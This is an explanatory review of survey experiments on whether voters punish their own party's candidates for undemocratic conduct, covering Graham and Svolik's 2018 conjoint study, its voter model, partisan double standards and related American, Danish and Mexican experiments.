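# Do Voters Punish Their Own Side for Undemocratic Conduct? The Experiments, and What They Imply for an AI-Enabled Power Grab

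## Voters as a check on leaders who break democratic rules

In democratic backsliding, elected leaders gradually weaken elections, civil liberties or checks on the executive. Because these leaders must still face elections, at least for a while, the public can vote them out, which it cannot do after a military coup. Since about 2018, political scientists have run survey experiments to test whether people would vote against a politician of their own party who breaks democratic rules. In *Hvorfor stemmer vi på udemokratiske politikere?* ("Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?"), a September 2026 Danish review of this research, Krishnarajan concludes that most voters put party loyalty first.

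How many voters abandon their own side when it acts undemocratically, and why do the rest stay? Do voters' survey answers predict what they do in real elections and protests? If AI systems replaced the many people whose cooperation a would-be autocrat once needed, would a divided public mobilize against an illegitimate seizure of power by a leader whom half of it prefers?

### Backsliding by elected leaders

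Freedom House, an American organization, rates countries each year as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik (2019) examined the 197 times between 1973 and 2018 that Freedom House downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. In 88 of them an elected incumbent had subverted democracy, and in 46 the military had staged a coup. Most of the rest involved civil conflict, political instability or further tightening by unelected rulers. Takeovers by incumbents were only slightly more common than coups before the 1990s, but they have accounted for four out of five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s.

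Such a takeover usually stretches over several elections and follows constitutional procedures. The leader wins the executive and then gains control of the legislature, which abolishes term limits, subordinates the courts or expands the president's powers. Few of these steps look like the end of democracy when they happen. Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary for two terms by the time Freedom House downgraded the country to Partly Free in 2019, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had led Turkey for more than a decade before it was rated Not Free in 2018. The opposition and the press in both countries had complained loudly throughout, so voters had plenty of warning.

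Many of the steps are also legal. In the United States, a state legislature can legally redraw electoral districts to favor the majority party (gerrymandering), and its members can claim that they are only correcting an unfair map. The term *violation* therefore covers any act or proposal by a politician that breaks a basic democratic principle, whether or not it is legal.

The trend has continued since Svolik's count. In its 2026 report, the V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that scores countries on democracy, identified 44 countries as moving toward autocracy. They hold 41 percent of the world's population, according to Democracy Without Borders, and the ten new entries include Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the 44, such as Cambodia, were not democracies to begin with. The V-Dem Institute reports that over the past 25 years,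 leaders moving their countries toward autocracy have targeted freedom of expression most often, followed by the rule of law and checks and balances.

Voters seldom ask in advance for leaders to break democratic rules. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (Carothers and Hartnett, 2024) examined the elections that brought backsliding leaders to power in twelve countries. Only three of the winners had campaigned on specific antidemocratic promises: Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines and Donald Trump in the United States, both in 2016, and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil in 2018. Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan first won as a democratic alternative to the established parties. But several of the twelve stayed popular once their conduct was plain to see, so voters' ignorance at the first election can't explain their later support. Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, for example, won reelection in 2024 with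 almost 85 percent of the vote.

### Why a leader would obey the rules

No higher authority can make a national government hold elections. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, compares this to a contract that no third party can enforce. Democracy therefore survives only if those in power find it in their own interest to keep to the rules. Political scientists call such a democracy *self-enforcing*, a term Fearon traces to Adam Przeworski's 1991 work.

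Leaders have that interest because they fear losing power. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, offer an electoral version of this idea: democracy is self-enforcing when politicians expect that, if they behaved undemocratically, they would lose because enough of their own supporters would vote for a competitor. Supporters matter because the leader's opponents would vote against him anyway. The political scientist Barry Weingast, quoted by Econlib, gives an early American example. In the presidential election of 1800, enough Federalist voters agreed with Thomas Jefferson that their own party was abusing its powers, switched sides, and voted President John Adams out of office.

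Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explains why such desertions are hard to count on. He treats the policing of a government as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups, and the groups can stop him only by resisting together.

In an invented example, two groups, A and B, each have 8 units of well-being a year when the ruler respects their rights and 2 when he does not. A group loses 1 unit by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups take part. The ruler attacks the rights of B alone. If B resists alone, it ends up with 1 unit instead of 2, so it will resist only if it expects A to join. But joining would reduce A's well-being from 8 to 7. If only one year matters, A does not join, B does not resist, and the ruler's attack succeeds.

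Helping B can become worthwhile for A when the groups face the ruler over many years. Suppose everyone expects that if A abandons B now, the two groups will stop cooperating and the ruler will exploit both from then on. By staying at home, A saves 1 unit this year but loses 6 in every later year. If A values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, it should help B whenever 6*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means whenever *d* is at least one seventh. Even a very shortsighted group should therefore defend its rival. A ruler who expects the two groups to act together does better to leave both alone, and this is the self-enforcing equilibrium Weingast describes.

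Unfortunately, another outcome is also stable. The ruler could share with A some of what he takes from B. If A gets 9 a year and trusts the arrangement to last, it has no reason to help B, however much it cares about the future. A backsliding leader offers his own party a similar bargain, but with a tax cut, a court appointment or a border policy that its members badly want instead of a payment. The bargain is weak because A has to trust a ruler who can stop paying once he has escaped all checks.

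Two remedies recur in this literature, and Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that a lasting constitution needs both. It has to lower the stakes of politics, so that losing power is bearable, and it has to create focal points, which are limits so well known that citizens can recognize a transgression and react to it together. In Fearon's account, elections provide the focal point. The ruler in his model falls only if enough citizens protest, and a person who expects nobody else to turn out has no reason to protest alone. When people can observe only how the government has treated them personally, and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler ends up keeping everything. Regular elections change this because everybody knows the date. If the ruler cancels the vote or blatantly rigs it, all citizens learn of it at once and know that the others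 have too.

Backsliding by small legal steps avoids exactly that moment. There may never be a day on which everyone sees the line crossed.

The citizens in Weingast's and Fearon's models resist by protest or rebellion, whereas those in Graham and Svolik's only have to vote for a different candidate. *Mobilization* means collective action that requires personal sacrifice, such as protests, strikes or refusal to cooperate. People who would vote against a leader may still be unwilling to risk their jobs or their lives to remove him. Svolik notes that in a February 1973 survey in Santiago, 73 percent of respondents opposed a military government for Chile. The army took power seven months later, and Chileans who resisted faced death, torture or prison. Most of the experiments concern voting, which demands less of people, so one would expect the public check to be strongest there.

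### What people say about democracy and what they do

Most Americans say they support democracy when asked directly. Graham and Svolik report that more than 85 percent agree or strongly agree that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government. In a more recent survey, Kettering Foundation and Gallup's *Is Democracy Working?* (2025), two-thirds of Americans agreed that democracy is the best form of government. But 23 percent chose a neutral answer in that survey, so the two figures are not comparable and the gap between them is not evidence of a decline.

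High agreement has not protected democracies elsewhere. Between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans endorsed similar statements throughout the 2000s, while Hugo Chávez dismantled the country's democratic institutions and won elections.

Svolik sees two faults in such questions. People know which answer is respectable and, more seriously, they give up nothing by agreeing. The pollster doesn't ask what they would give up for democracy, but voters have to decide this in a real election because they choose between whole candidates. Matthew Graham, in an interview for Niskanen Center's *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding?* (2020), called this a bundled choice: voters can't pick more democracy on its own, only a candidate who also comes with a party, a set of policies and a personal history.

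A poll from Argentina, which Svolik takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, shows how people respond when supporting democracy could hurt their own interests. In March 1966 Gallup asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad for the government to ban the Peronists, a movement with a redistributive and pro-labor program, from future elections. The most educated respondents objected least. Educated people normally support democracy more strongly, in Argentina as elsewhere, so a weaker belief in democracy is an unlikely explanation. Svolik's explanation is that educated Argentines were also better off and had more to lose from a Peronist victory. This inference is indirect, since the poll did not measure motives, but it fits what researchers later found in experiments.

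Voters must give up more to defend democracy as *polarization*, the distance between the two political sides, increases. That distance can be in policy, as when one party wants to ban what the other wants to subsidize, or in feeling. Political scientists call dislike of the other side *affective polarization*. The two kinds often occur together, but people may loathe a party whose program differs only modestly from their own. Either kind makes it harder for voters to abandon a *co-partisan*, a politician of their own party, for a candidate of the opposing party, the *out-party*.

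### How the experiments work

To measure what people would give up, researchers present them with the package. In a *candidate-choice experiment*, also called a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two invented candidates whose traits the researchers assign at random. A respondent might see this pair, made up here for illustration:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 58, owns a hardware store | 44, nurse |
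| Party | Democrat | Republican |
| Taxes | Raise the state income tax on high earners | Cut the state income tax for everyone |
| Immigration | Expand services for new immigrants | Cooperate more closely with federal border agents |
| Other position | Bar newspapers that criticize the governor from the state capitol | Publish the legislature's calendar a month earlier |

The violation is in the bottom row, on the left. Nothing marks it as special, and respondents must decide from the wording whether it threatens democracy. A Democrat who objects to it can act on that only by choosing a Republican who wants lower taxes and stricter immigration enforcement. A Republican gives up nothing by rejecting Candidate 1, so that choice reveals little about how much they value a free press.

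One person's choice proves nothing either, since a Democrat might just prefer nurses, so the experiment compares many choices. Other respondents see a Democratic candidate with a harmless position in the bottom row instead of the violation. Because chance decides who sees what, the other traits balance out across a large sample, and any remaining difference in the vote is the effect of the violation.

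Suppose that 80 of every 100 Democrats choose their party's candidate when the bottom row is harmless, and 72 do when it contains the press ban. The *punishment* is the vote share that the candidate loses by committing the violation, which is 8 percentage points among these voters. The *defection rate* is the share of would-be supporters who switch away, which is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. The two are easy to confuse, but a candidate with few supporters can have a high defection rate and still lose only a few points.

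A *vignette experiment* is simpler. Respondents read one short scenario, in which the researchers randomly vary one or a few details, and then answer questions about it. For example, everyone might read that a governor has postponed local elections by six months, but the governor is a Democrat in half of the copies and a Republican in the other half. If Democrats judge the postponement more mildly when a Democrat orders it, and Republicans judge it more mildly when a Republican does, both are applying a *double standard*. The researcher can also ask respondents whether they consider the act undemocratic. A choice between two candidates can't reveal this, because a voter who sticks with Candidate 1 may have noticed the press ban and accepted it, or may never have thought of it as a violation.

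## The American experiment that set the pattern

In August and September 2018, Graham and Svolik ran a candidate-choice experiment on a nationally representative sample of American voters. Later researchers have copied, extended and challenged it. Graham and Svolik built the experiment around a small mathematical model of what a voter gives up by rejecting an undemocratic candidate. The model explains most of what they found, including why their estimate of how much voters punish such a candidate drops from 11.7 points to 3.5 once the invented candidates start to resemble real ones.

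### What it costs to desert a candidate

In an election with one policy issue, every voter has a favorite position *x* on a line from left to right, and every candidate has a platform *p* on the same line. A voter's payoff from a candidate is

payoff = −α(*x* − *p*)² − δ*M*

The first part is her loss from a policy she does not want. Because the distance is squared, a platform twice as far from her own position is four times as bad. α measures how much she cares about the issue. If there are several issues, she adds up the policy losses from each. *M* equals 1 if the candidate has committed a violation and 0 if he has not, so δ is the penalty she attaches to a violation.

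Graham and Svolik's model gives every voter the same δ, so in the model a voter who stays with a violator dislikes the violation exactly as much as one who deserts him, but would lose more by leaving.

Put Candidate 1 on the right and Candidate 2 on the left, with a gap *g* between their platforms. If both have clean records, voters divide at the midpoint *m*. If Candidate 1 commits a violation, a voter to the right of the midpoint still likes his policies better, and subtracting one policy loss from the other shows by how much: 2α*g*(*x* − *m*). She stays with him if this advantage is larger than δ. For the swing voter the two are exactly equal, which puts her at

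*x* = *m* + δ / (2α*g*)

Graham and Svolik illustrate the model with α = 8, δ = 2 and platforms at 0.2 and −0.2. The midpoint is 0 and the gap is 0.4, so the swing voter is at 2/(2 × 8 × 0.4) = 0.3125. Everyone between 0 and 0.3125 prefers Candidate 1's policies but votes for his opponent. Even the voter at 0.2, whose favorite policy is his platform, does so, because switching lowers her policy utility by 8 × 0.4² = 1.28, which is less than the penalty of 2.

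If Candidate 2 is the violator, he likewise loses everyone between −0.3125 and 0. Graham and Svolik call the people between −0.3125 and 0.3125 "democracy first" voters, because they vote against the violator whichever side he comes from. They call everyone further out "policy first" voters.

If the platforms move to 0.4 and −0.4, the gap between them doubles and the swing voter is at 0.15625, half as far from the midpoint as before. The voter who agrees with Candidate 1 on everything now stays with him, because she would lose 8 × 0.8² = 5.12 by leaving. The range of democracy-first voters has halved solely because the candidates moved apart, without any voter changing her mind about policy or democracy. Doubling α, so that everyone cares twice as much about the issue, would have the same effect.

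The number of votes a violator loses also depends on how many voters are in that range, so he loses fewer when voters have gathered at the two ends than when most are near the center.

A second issue can make a voter more likely to stay with a candidate who commits a violation, or more likely to leave him. Suppose, as in an example from Graham and Svolik's *Appendix* (2019), that voters weight a second issue half as heavily as the first, with the platforms again at 0.2 and −0.2 on both. A voter at 0.25 on the first issue gains 1.6 from Candidate 1's policy there, which is too little to outweigh a violation. If she is also at 0.25 on the second issue, she gains another 0.8, and the total of 2.4 is enough to keep her. If she is at −0.25 on the second issue, she loses 0.8 instead, and her net gain of 0.8 is far too small to keep her. Political scientists call preferences like hers in the last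 case *cross-cutting*, and many have long thought that democracy is safer when such preferences are common.

Real people also choose candidates for reasons the model leaves out. Graham and Svolik therefore add a random element to each payoff, so that each voter has a probability of backing a candidate and there is no longer a sharp dividing line. With the original single-issue values, a voter at 0.156 has a 73 percent chance of backing Candidate 1 if the candidate is clean and a 27 percent chance if the candidate is undemocratic. The drop is largest at this position. For a voter at 1, on the far right, the chance falls from 99.8 to 98.8 percent. Deserters should therefore come mostly from a candidate's lukewarm supporters.

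### The design

The 1,691 respondents each made 16 choices between two candidates for a state legislature. They saw each candidate's age, gender, race, profession, years of experience and party, along with two policy platforms and one further item, either a violation or something harmless. One platform concerned state income taxes or school funding, and the other concerned immigration or marijuana. Each issue had four possible platforms, from very liberal to very conservative. The experiment assigned all of these details at random, so a respondent could easily see a Republican who wanted high taxes and legal marijuana.

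Graham and Svolik wrote eight violations, which cover three democratic principles:

| Principle | What the candidate did or said |
|---|---|
| Fair elections | Backed new district lines worth 2 additional seats to his party, although it had slipped in the polls |
| Fair elections | Backed new district lines worth 10 additional seats, in the same circumstances |
| Fair elections | Backed a plan for fewer polling stations where the other party is strong |
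| Checks and balances | Said his party's governor should govern by executive order if the other party's legislators refuse to cooperate |
| Checks and balances | Said his party's governor should disregard unwelcome rulings by judges whom the other party appointed |
| Civil liberties | Said his party's governor should prosecute reporters who allege misconduct and won't name their sources |
| Civil liberties | Said his party's governor should forbid far-left rallies in the state capital |
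| Civil liberties | Said his party's governor should forbid far-right rallies in the state capital |

A politician of either party might plausibly do any of these things, and the wording avoids loaded terms such as "gerrymandering." The appendix gives real precedents. Martin O'Malley, Maryland's Democratic governor at the time, later admitted that he had intended the state's 2011 map to move a congressional seat from the Republicans to his own party. In Wisconsin, the Republican legislature limited each city to one early-voting site, until a court struck the law down. Real violations of civil liberties are rarely as explicit as those in the table, but politicians do openly voice such positions and occasionally act on them.

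One to three weeks before the experiment, the same people rated a list of political practices, and the vast majority correctly called these violations undemocratic. Respondents also scored all 16 policy platforms from 0 to 100, so Graham and Svolik could calculate how far each respondent's policy views were from each candidate's.

Eleven of the 16 choices are the core of the experiment. In four, both candidates had a harmless item, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In the other seven, one candidate had a violation instead. The four contests without a violation are the control, so the harmless items should not themselves affect the vote. None of the seven harmless items that Graham and Svolik used had a detectable effect.

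### How much a violation costs

Across all contests, a violation cut a candidate's vote share from 50.0 to 38.3 percent, a loss of 11.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) runs from 10.0 to 13.5 points. In a real election, a drop from an even race to a 38 to 62 loss would be a disaster for the candidate. Graham and Svolik are still pessimistic, because of which voters deserted the candidate and which stayed.

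As the model predicts, the voters who abandoned the violator mostly had little at stake. He lost 12.9 points among respondents who saw little policy difference between the two candidates, but 3.0 among those who strongly favored one candidate's policies. The second estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −4.1 to 11.1, so the fourfold difference is only approximate. The violator lost 15.9 points when the candidates' platforms were the same or their differences canceled out, and he lost less as the platforms moved apart.

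In 78 percent of the experiment's contests, the candidates were close enough on policy that most voters who preferred the violator's policies still chose his opponent. The average penalty of 11.7 points comes largely from these contests.

Party loyalty also made respondents less willing to punish violations. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1 percent chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate had committed a violation. When their own party's candidate had committed one, 54.8 percent still chose him. He lost 8.3 points, which means 13.1 percent of his would-be supporters defected (8.3 out of 63.1).

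Graham and Svolik's summary describes the 13.1 percent as a share of all respondents, but it is a share of those who would otherwise have backed their party's candidate. The choice of base makes a large difference for the out-party candidate, whose support fell from 37.0 percent to 24.4 percent after a violation. He lost about one and a half times as many points as the co-partisan (12.6 against 8.3), but his defection rate was more than two and a half times as high (34.1 percent against 13.1). Points decide an election, but the defection rate is a better guide to how loyal a candidate's supporters are. By the same arithmetic, the overall punishment of 11.7 points means that 23 percent of a violator's would-be supporters left him.

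Party loyalty starts at 63.1 percent, which may seem low, because the candidates' platforms were random. Even when neither candidate had done anything undemocratic, over a third of partisans chose the other party's candidate, presumably often because that candidate happened to share more of their views.

The more strongly people were attached to their party, the less likely they were to desert an undemocratic co-partisan. Among partisans, only independents who lean toward a party deserted him in large enough numbers to defeat him. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans split about evenly, and a majority of strong partisans elected him. Partisans also judged the other party's violations much more harshly than their own party's. Graham and Svolik estimate this leniency at close to 50 percent. Democratic and Republican voters behaved similarly. In cross-party contests, an undemocratic Democrat lost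 9.9 points and an undemocratic Republican lost 10.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

The kind of violation made less difference than one might expect. Candidates lost the most support for wanting to prosecute journalists (16.1 points), followed by wanting to ignore court rulings (14.1). They lost the least for the two-seat redistricting plan (10.6), rule by executive order (10.5) and a ban on rallies (10.2).

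Two of the 16 choices involved misconduct unrelated to democracy: a conviction for underpaying federal income tax, and reports of several extramarital affairs. Voters punished both more severely than violations of democratic principles. The tax comparison is a little unfair, because a conviction is an established fact and five of the eight violations are only remarks about what a governor should do. That objection applies less to the affairs, which were only reported.

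Respondents punished violations somewhat more in contests within one party, where a Republican who rejects an undemocratic Republican still gets a Republican, than in contests between parties (13.3 points against 10.4). But party primaries may be less of a safeguard than this difference suggests, because much of the extra punishment came from supporters of the other party, and most states do not let them vote in the primary. When both candidates were Democrats, Republicans punished the violator most, and the reverse held for two Republicans.

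Some loyalists may also punish a violator by staying at home, which a forced choice between two candidates can't detect. Graham and Svolik asked separately about turnout and found that the more strongly respondents preferred an undemocratic candidate, the more likely they were to abstain. When a supporter abstains, the violator's margin falls by one vote, half as much as if she had switched to his opponent.

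Finally, Graham and Svolik used all the choices together to estimate how much weight voters gave to each consideration. Democracy got about 18 percent, compared with 33 percent for social policy, 27 percent for economic policy and 22 percent for party. The typical voter would make a substantial sacrifice on economic policy to avoid a violator, accepting a position about half the scale further from her own. But she would not accept a candidate of the other party, because the party label alone outweighed the violation.

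Voters' own finances may compete even more strongly with their commitment to democratic norms. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment by Erik Nisbet and Chloe Mortenson in which Americans' financial interests often outweighed that commitment.

### Why the punishment shrinks with realistic candidates

Random platforms produce candidates who rarely exist, such as a Democrat to the right of his Republican opponent on both taxes and immigration. Graham and Svolik acknowledge the problem and deal with it by discarding the least realistic contests in three steps:

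| Contests counted | Punishment in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Only a Democrat against a Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| Also, the two differ in policy | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| Also, the Republican is to the right on both issues | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

The respondents in every row come from the same sample, and their attachment to democracy need not differ between rows. The rows differ in how much a voter loses by abandoning a violator. In the full set of contests, the Republican often agrees with a Democratic voter about taxes or immigration, which makes it easier for her to abandon her own party's violator. When both candidates hold the views typical of their parties, switching means she loses on party, taxes and immigration.

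A hypothetical election shows how large this effect can be. Half the voters favor each party. Every voter gives party, taxes and immigration a weight of 1 unit each and subtracts 2 units for a violation, and chance plays the same part as in Graham and Svolik's model. If each voter prefers their own party's candidate on one policy and the opponent on the other, that candidate leads by only 1 unit, and a candidate who commits a violation drops from 50 to about 16 percent of the vote. If each voter prefers their own party's candidate on both policies, the lead is 3 units, and the violator drops only to 37 percent. The punishment falls from 34 points to 13, although every voter objects to the violation as much as before.

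Graham and Svolik rely on the 3.5-point estimate in their conclusion, where they call their findings a sobering upper bound on what ordinary people can do to defend democracy. The estimate is weak evidence by itself because its interval includes both zero and 9 points. The data are therefore consistent with voters in realistic contests imposing no punishment at all, or one large enough to decide many elections.

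The interval is this wide because few contests meet all the conditions. If each of the four platforms is equally likely, a Republican is to the right of a Democrat on both issues in only 9 of every 64 cross-party contests. The evidence for the decline itself is stronger, because the top of the last interval, 9.5, is below the bottom of the first, 10.0, and the model had predicted a decline before anyone saw the data.

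### What an average can hide

All of these results are averages over many voters and pairs of candidates. Researchers usually report the results of conjoint experiments as an *average marginal component effect*, which is how much one trait changes a candidate's support, averaged over all respondents and all the combinations of other traits in the experiment. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that a negative effect does not prove that most people dislike the trait, and that the effect can even be negative when a majority prefers it.

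The trouble comes from mixing how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. Suppose 60 of 100 voters mildly like a redistricting plan, but they vote by party and let the plan decide only when both candidates belong to the same party. The other 40 detest the plan and vote against anyone who supports it.

When a candidate who supports the plan runs against one from his own party who opposes it, he wins by 60 to 40. When the candidate who opposes it is from the other party, he gets only the votes of people who like the plan and share his party. If the people who like the plan are evenly split between the parties, he loses by 30 to 70. A researcher who shows both kinds of contest equally often will find that supporting the plan reduces a candidate's average vote from 50 to 45 percent, so the plan looks unpopular even though 60 percent of the voters like it.

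The result also depends on which contests the researcher chooses to show. If only one in five contests were between candidates of different parties, the same voters would give the plan's supporter an average of 54 percent, and the same plan would appear to help the candidate.

Bansak and colleagues defend the average in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. They show that it correctly measures how a trait changes a candidate's expected vote share, however much voters differ in the direction and strength of their preferences. In the example, a candidate who takes up the plan and faces an even mix of opponents will lose 5 points on average, which is a sensible measure of what the candidate risks. They also propose a way to estimate a trait's effect on the probability of winning, which average vote share does not measure.

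The dispute weakens Graham and Svolik's results less than it might have. A hidden majority in favor of violations is unlikely, because the violator lost votes in every group they examined, whether they grouped respondents by party or by how close respondents were to each candidate's policies. Most respondents had also called the violations undemocratic beforehand.

But an average of 11.7 points could reflect either a small group of voters who won't tolerate any violation and a large group who don't care, or a mild dislike that nearly everyone shares. The model assumes the second. A leader would face quite different risks in the two cases, because in a polarized election a committed minority might still desert him, while a mild dislike shared by most voters would count for little.

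The mix of contests matters more here. Bansak and colleagues' defense concerns the expected vote share in whatever mix of candidates the researcher has chosen, so it supports a forecast about real elections only if that mix resembles real ones. The mixes behind the 11.7 points and the 18 percent weight on democracy do not, and the 18 percent could well differ if the candidates' platforms followed party lines.

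### Another American experiment, and the exception of voter ID

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, ran a similar experiment online in late October 2018, just before the midterm elections. About 1,000 people made ten choices each. According to the University of Rochester's *Would you vote for a Democrat who behaves like a Republican?*, the researchers built on Graham and Svolik's work, so the two experiments share a basic design and any faults in it. Each Bright Line Watch candidate had a name, a party, positions on taxes and racial discrimination, and four positions on democratic conduct, rather than the one in Graham and Svolik's experiment.

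Party again mattered most. Both Democrats and Republicans were about 19 points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party than one from the other party. A candidate lost between 4 and 13 points by saying that politicians should supervise investigations of other politicians, that officials may disregard court decisions they consider political, or that he would stand up to the other party instead of working with it. The last of these is ordinary partisanship and would hardly count as a violation in the sense used here. Democrats, Republicans and independents all penalized candidates for these positions.

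Some policies mattered about as much as the violations did. Banerjee (2018), in *New survey shows bipartisan support for independent investigations*, reports that a promise to raise taxes on the wealthy made Democrats 11.5 points more likely to choose a candidate and Republicans nearly 9 points less likely. A promise of more government protection for minorities gained 13 points among Democrats and lost nearly 4 among Republicans. For a Democratic voter, a candidate's tax plan could therefore make up for most or all of the harm he proposed to do to the courts.

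The penalties are mostly smaller than Graham and Svolik's range of 10.2 to 16.1 points. The difference is probably weak evidence about voters, because the two teams used different violations and a single bad position may stand out less when it is one of four. Both teams found that people of both parties dislike violations but care more about party.

Voter ID laws were the exception. Requiring people to show ID at the polls can keep some eligible citizens from voting, and Bright Line Watch treated support for these laws as a threat to equal access. Democrats punished candidates who favored them, but independents were 8 points more likely to choose those candidates, and Republicans 17 points more likely. An average over all voters would have hidden this split, because the gains among Republicans and independents partly cancel the losses among Democrats.

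The team later extended its study to large campaign donors. Carey, Clayton and colleagues (2022) found in *Who will defend democracy?* that donors, like voters, punished most violations regardless of the candidate's party. But donors split by party over voter ID even more sharply than voters did.

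## Weighing party against democracy, and judging by a double standard

Ruth and Carl, two hypothetical Democrats, both vote for a Democratic candidate who wants to bar critical newspapers from the state capitol. Ruth objects to the ban as strongly as she would if a Republican had proposed it, but she thinks the Republican in the race would be worse. Carl is only a little annoyed by the ban, though he would be furious if a Republican had proposed it. Ruth is weighing party against democracy and Carl is applying a double standard, but their votes look identical in a candidate-choice experiment.

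On a scale from 0 to 10, they might rate the candidates like this:

| | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat with a clean record | 10 | 10 |
| Points off if a Republican commits the violation | 5 | 5 |
| Points off if a Democrat commits it | 5 | 2 |
| Democrat who has committed it | 5 | 8 |
| His Republican opponent, with a clean record | 2 | 6 |

Ruth prefers the violator by 5 to 2, and Carl prefers him by 8 to 6. If Carl took 5 points off any violator, the Democrat would drop to 5, below the Republican's 6, and Carl would vote for the Republican. Ruth already applies a single standard, so urging her to be consistent would not change her vote. She lacks an acceptable alternative. If a clean Democrat whom both of them rate at 7 entered the race, Ruth would switch to him and Carl would not.

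Researchers can use a vignette experiment, or offer voters an alternative outside the two parties, to distinguish those who weigh party against democracy from those who judge by a double standard. They can also estimate from many votes whether voters punish a violation less when a co-partisan commits it than when an opponent does.

### The leniency in Americans' votes

Graham and Svolik made that estimate from their 2018 experiment. They replaced the fixed penalty δ in their model with δ(1 − π*I*), where *I* is 1 if the violator belongs to the voter's own party and 0 otherwise. When π is 0, voters are fully principled and punish both parties alike, and when π is 1, they punish only the out-party. In the example, Ruth's π is 0 and Carl's is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

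Graham and Svolik estimated π by adding a term to their statistical model of the vote that lets the penalty differ when the violator is a co-partisan. π is the share of the full penalty that disappears in that case. Their estimate is 0.484, so voters penalize a co-partisan about half as much as an opponent for the same violation. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.358 to 0.605, which excludes both 0 (equal penalties) and 1 (no penalty for a co-partisan).

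The defection rates from the same experiment, 13.1 percent for co-partisans and 34.1 percent for out-party candidates, make the double standard look larger than it is. A candidate who starts with more support has more firm supporters, so the same penalty drives away a smaller share of that candidate's voters. On the S-shaped curve that Graham and Svolik use to turn payoffs into votes, the penalty that cut an out-party candidate's support from 37.0 to 24.4 percent would have cut a co-partisan's from 63.1 to about 48 percent, a defection rate of 23 percent. The co-partisan's support actually fell to 54.8 percent, which gives the observed defection rate of 13.1 percent.

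This rough calculation treats all voters alike. It suggests that the double standard gained the violator about 6 points, enough to preserve his majority among his own party's voters. It also suggests that nearly half of those voters would have stayed with him without it, for reasons like Ruth's.

Even π may overstate how leniently people judge their own side. Many of the violations in the experiment help the violator's party, such as a map worth 10 extra seats. A Republican voter could condemn that map equally whichever party drew it, yet punish a Republican candidate less for it because she gets 10 more Republican legislators. We can't tell from votes alone whether she valued the extra seats or judged the violation more mildly.

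### Condemning the act and keeping the vote

*Why Don't Partisans Sanction Electoral Malpractice?* (Aarslew 2022) tests whether partisans fail to see their own party's malpractice as illegitimate, or see that it is and still don't vote against the party. In survey experiments in Denmark and Mexico, Aarslew told people about electoral malpractice and tracked, step by step, how they adjusted their views. He found no double standard in how partisans evaluated malpractice. They thought less of their own party when it cheated, but they had such a low opinion of the opposing parties that few changed their vote.

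Three later experiments in the United States, with about 8,800 respondents in total, had similar results. In the largest, people read about a fictional election in their state that one party had won either fairly, through misinformation, or through mail-in ballot fraud. When their own party had cheated, the share who would vote for the other party next time rose by only 6.4 percentage points. But their support for their own party, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, fell by 28 points, and their warmth toward the other party rose by 8.

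When the other party cheated, respondents' warmth toward it fell by 16 points, compared with 28 points for their own party when it cheated. A double standard should have produced a larger drop for the other party. The comparison is not quite fair, because respondents rated the other party at only 27 on average, which left little room to fall. Still, people who excuse whatever their own side does would not have lowered their rating of it that much.

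The experiments also offered an independent candidate. Most partisans who abandoned their own candidate chose the independent instead of crossing to the other party, as Ruth would.

The drop in attachment may not last. Respondents rated the parties right after reading the story, and the question asked how supportive they felt "based on the text you just read." That wording all but prompts them to report a reaction, and nobody checked whether the drop was still there a week later.

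People also reacted much less when the misconduct was easier to defend. In the second experiment, gerrymandering by their own party moved only 2 percent of respondents to the other side, compared with 6 percent for misinformation, and it lowered attachment by 4.4 points. In the third, respondents read about their party's gerrymandering in a mock article from either Fox News or MSNBC. The article moved 3 percent to the other party when it came from the channel that leans their way, and none when it came from the rival channel. This hints that people also stay loyal by disbelieving the report. The evidence is thin, because most of the differences between the two channels were within the margin of error and almost a third of respondents could not remember which channel their article came from.

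The type of violation may explain much of the disagreement between Aarslew and Graham and Svolik. Ballot fraud is harder to excuse than the redistricting plans and executive orders that Graham and Svolik tested. Politicians also offer excuses for what they do, and experiments usually leave these out. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 66 percent of Republican voters approved of their party's plans to redraw districts for an advantage in the 2026 elections, and 11 percent disapproved.

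### When one's own side holds power

A respondent like Ruth gives up nothing by saying that no president may ever shut down Congress, because she has no candidate to abandon. Her answer should therefore be the same under every president.

Many Americans' views on whether a president may close Congress depend on whether their party holds the presidency. Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024), in *It's Not Just Trump*, analyzed seven national surveys from 2006 to 2021 that asked whether a president could ever be justified in closing Congress. About 11 percent of people whose party did not hold the presidency said yes. Among the president's own partisans, the figure was almost 16 points higher. The president's partisans were more likely to say yes under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden.

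The gap widened when the president's opponents controlled part of Congress. Littvay and colleagues estimate that about 35 percent of the president's partisans then thought closing Congress could be justified, compared with 9 percent of the other party's. Under unified government, the figures were about 22 and 12 percent. People seem to object less to closing Congress when they would benefit more from it, which fits the suspicion that π partly measures benefit. But seven surveys are few for this comparison, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

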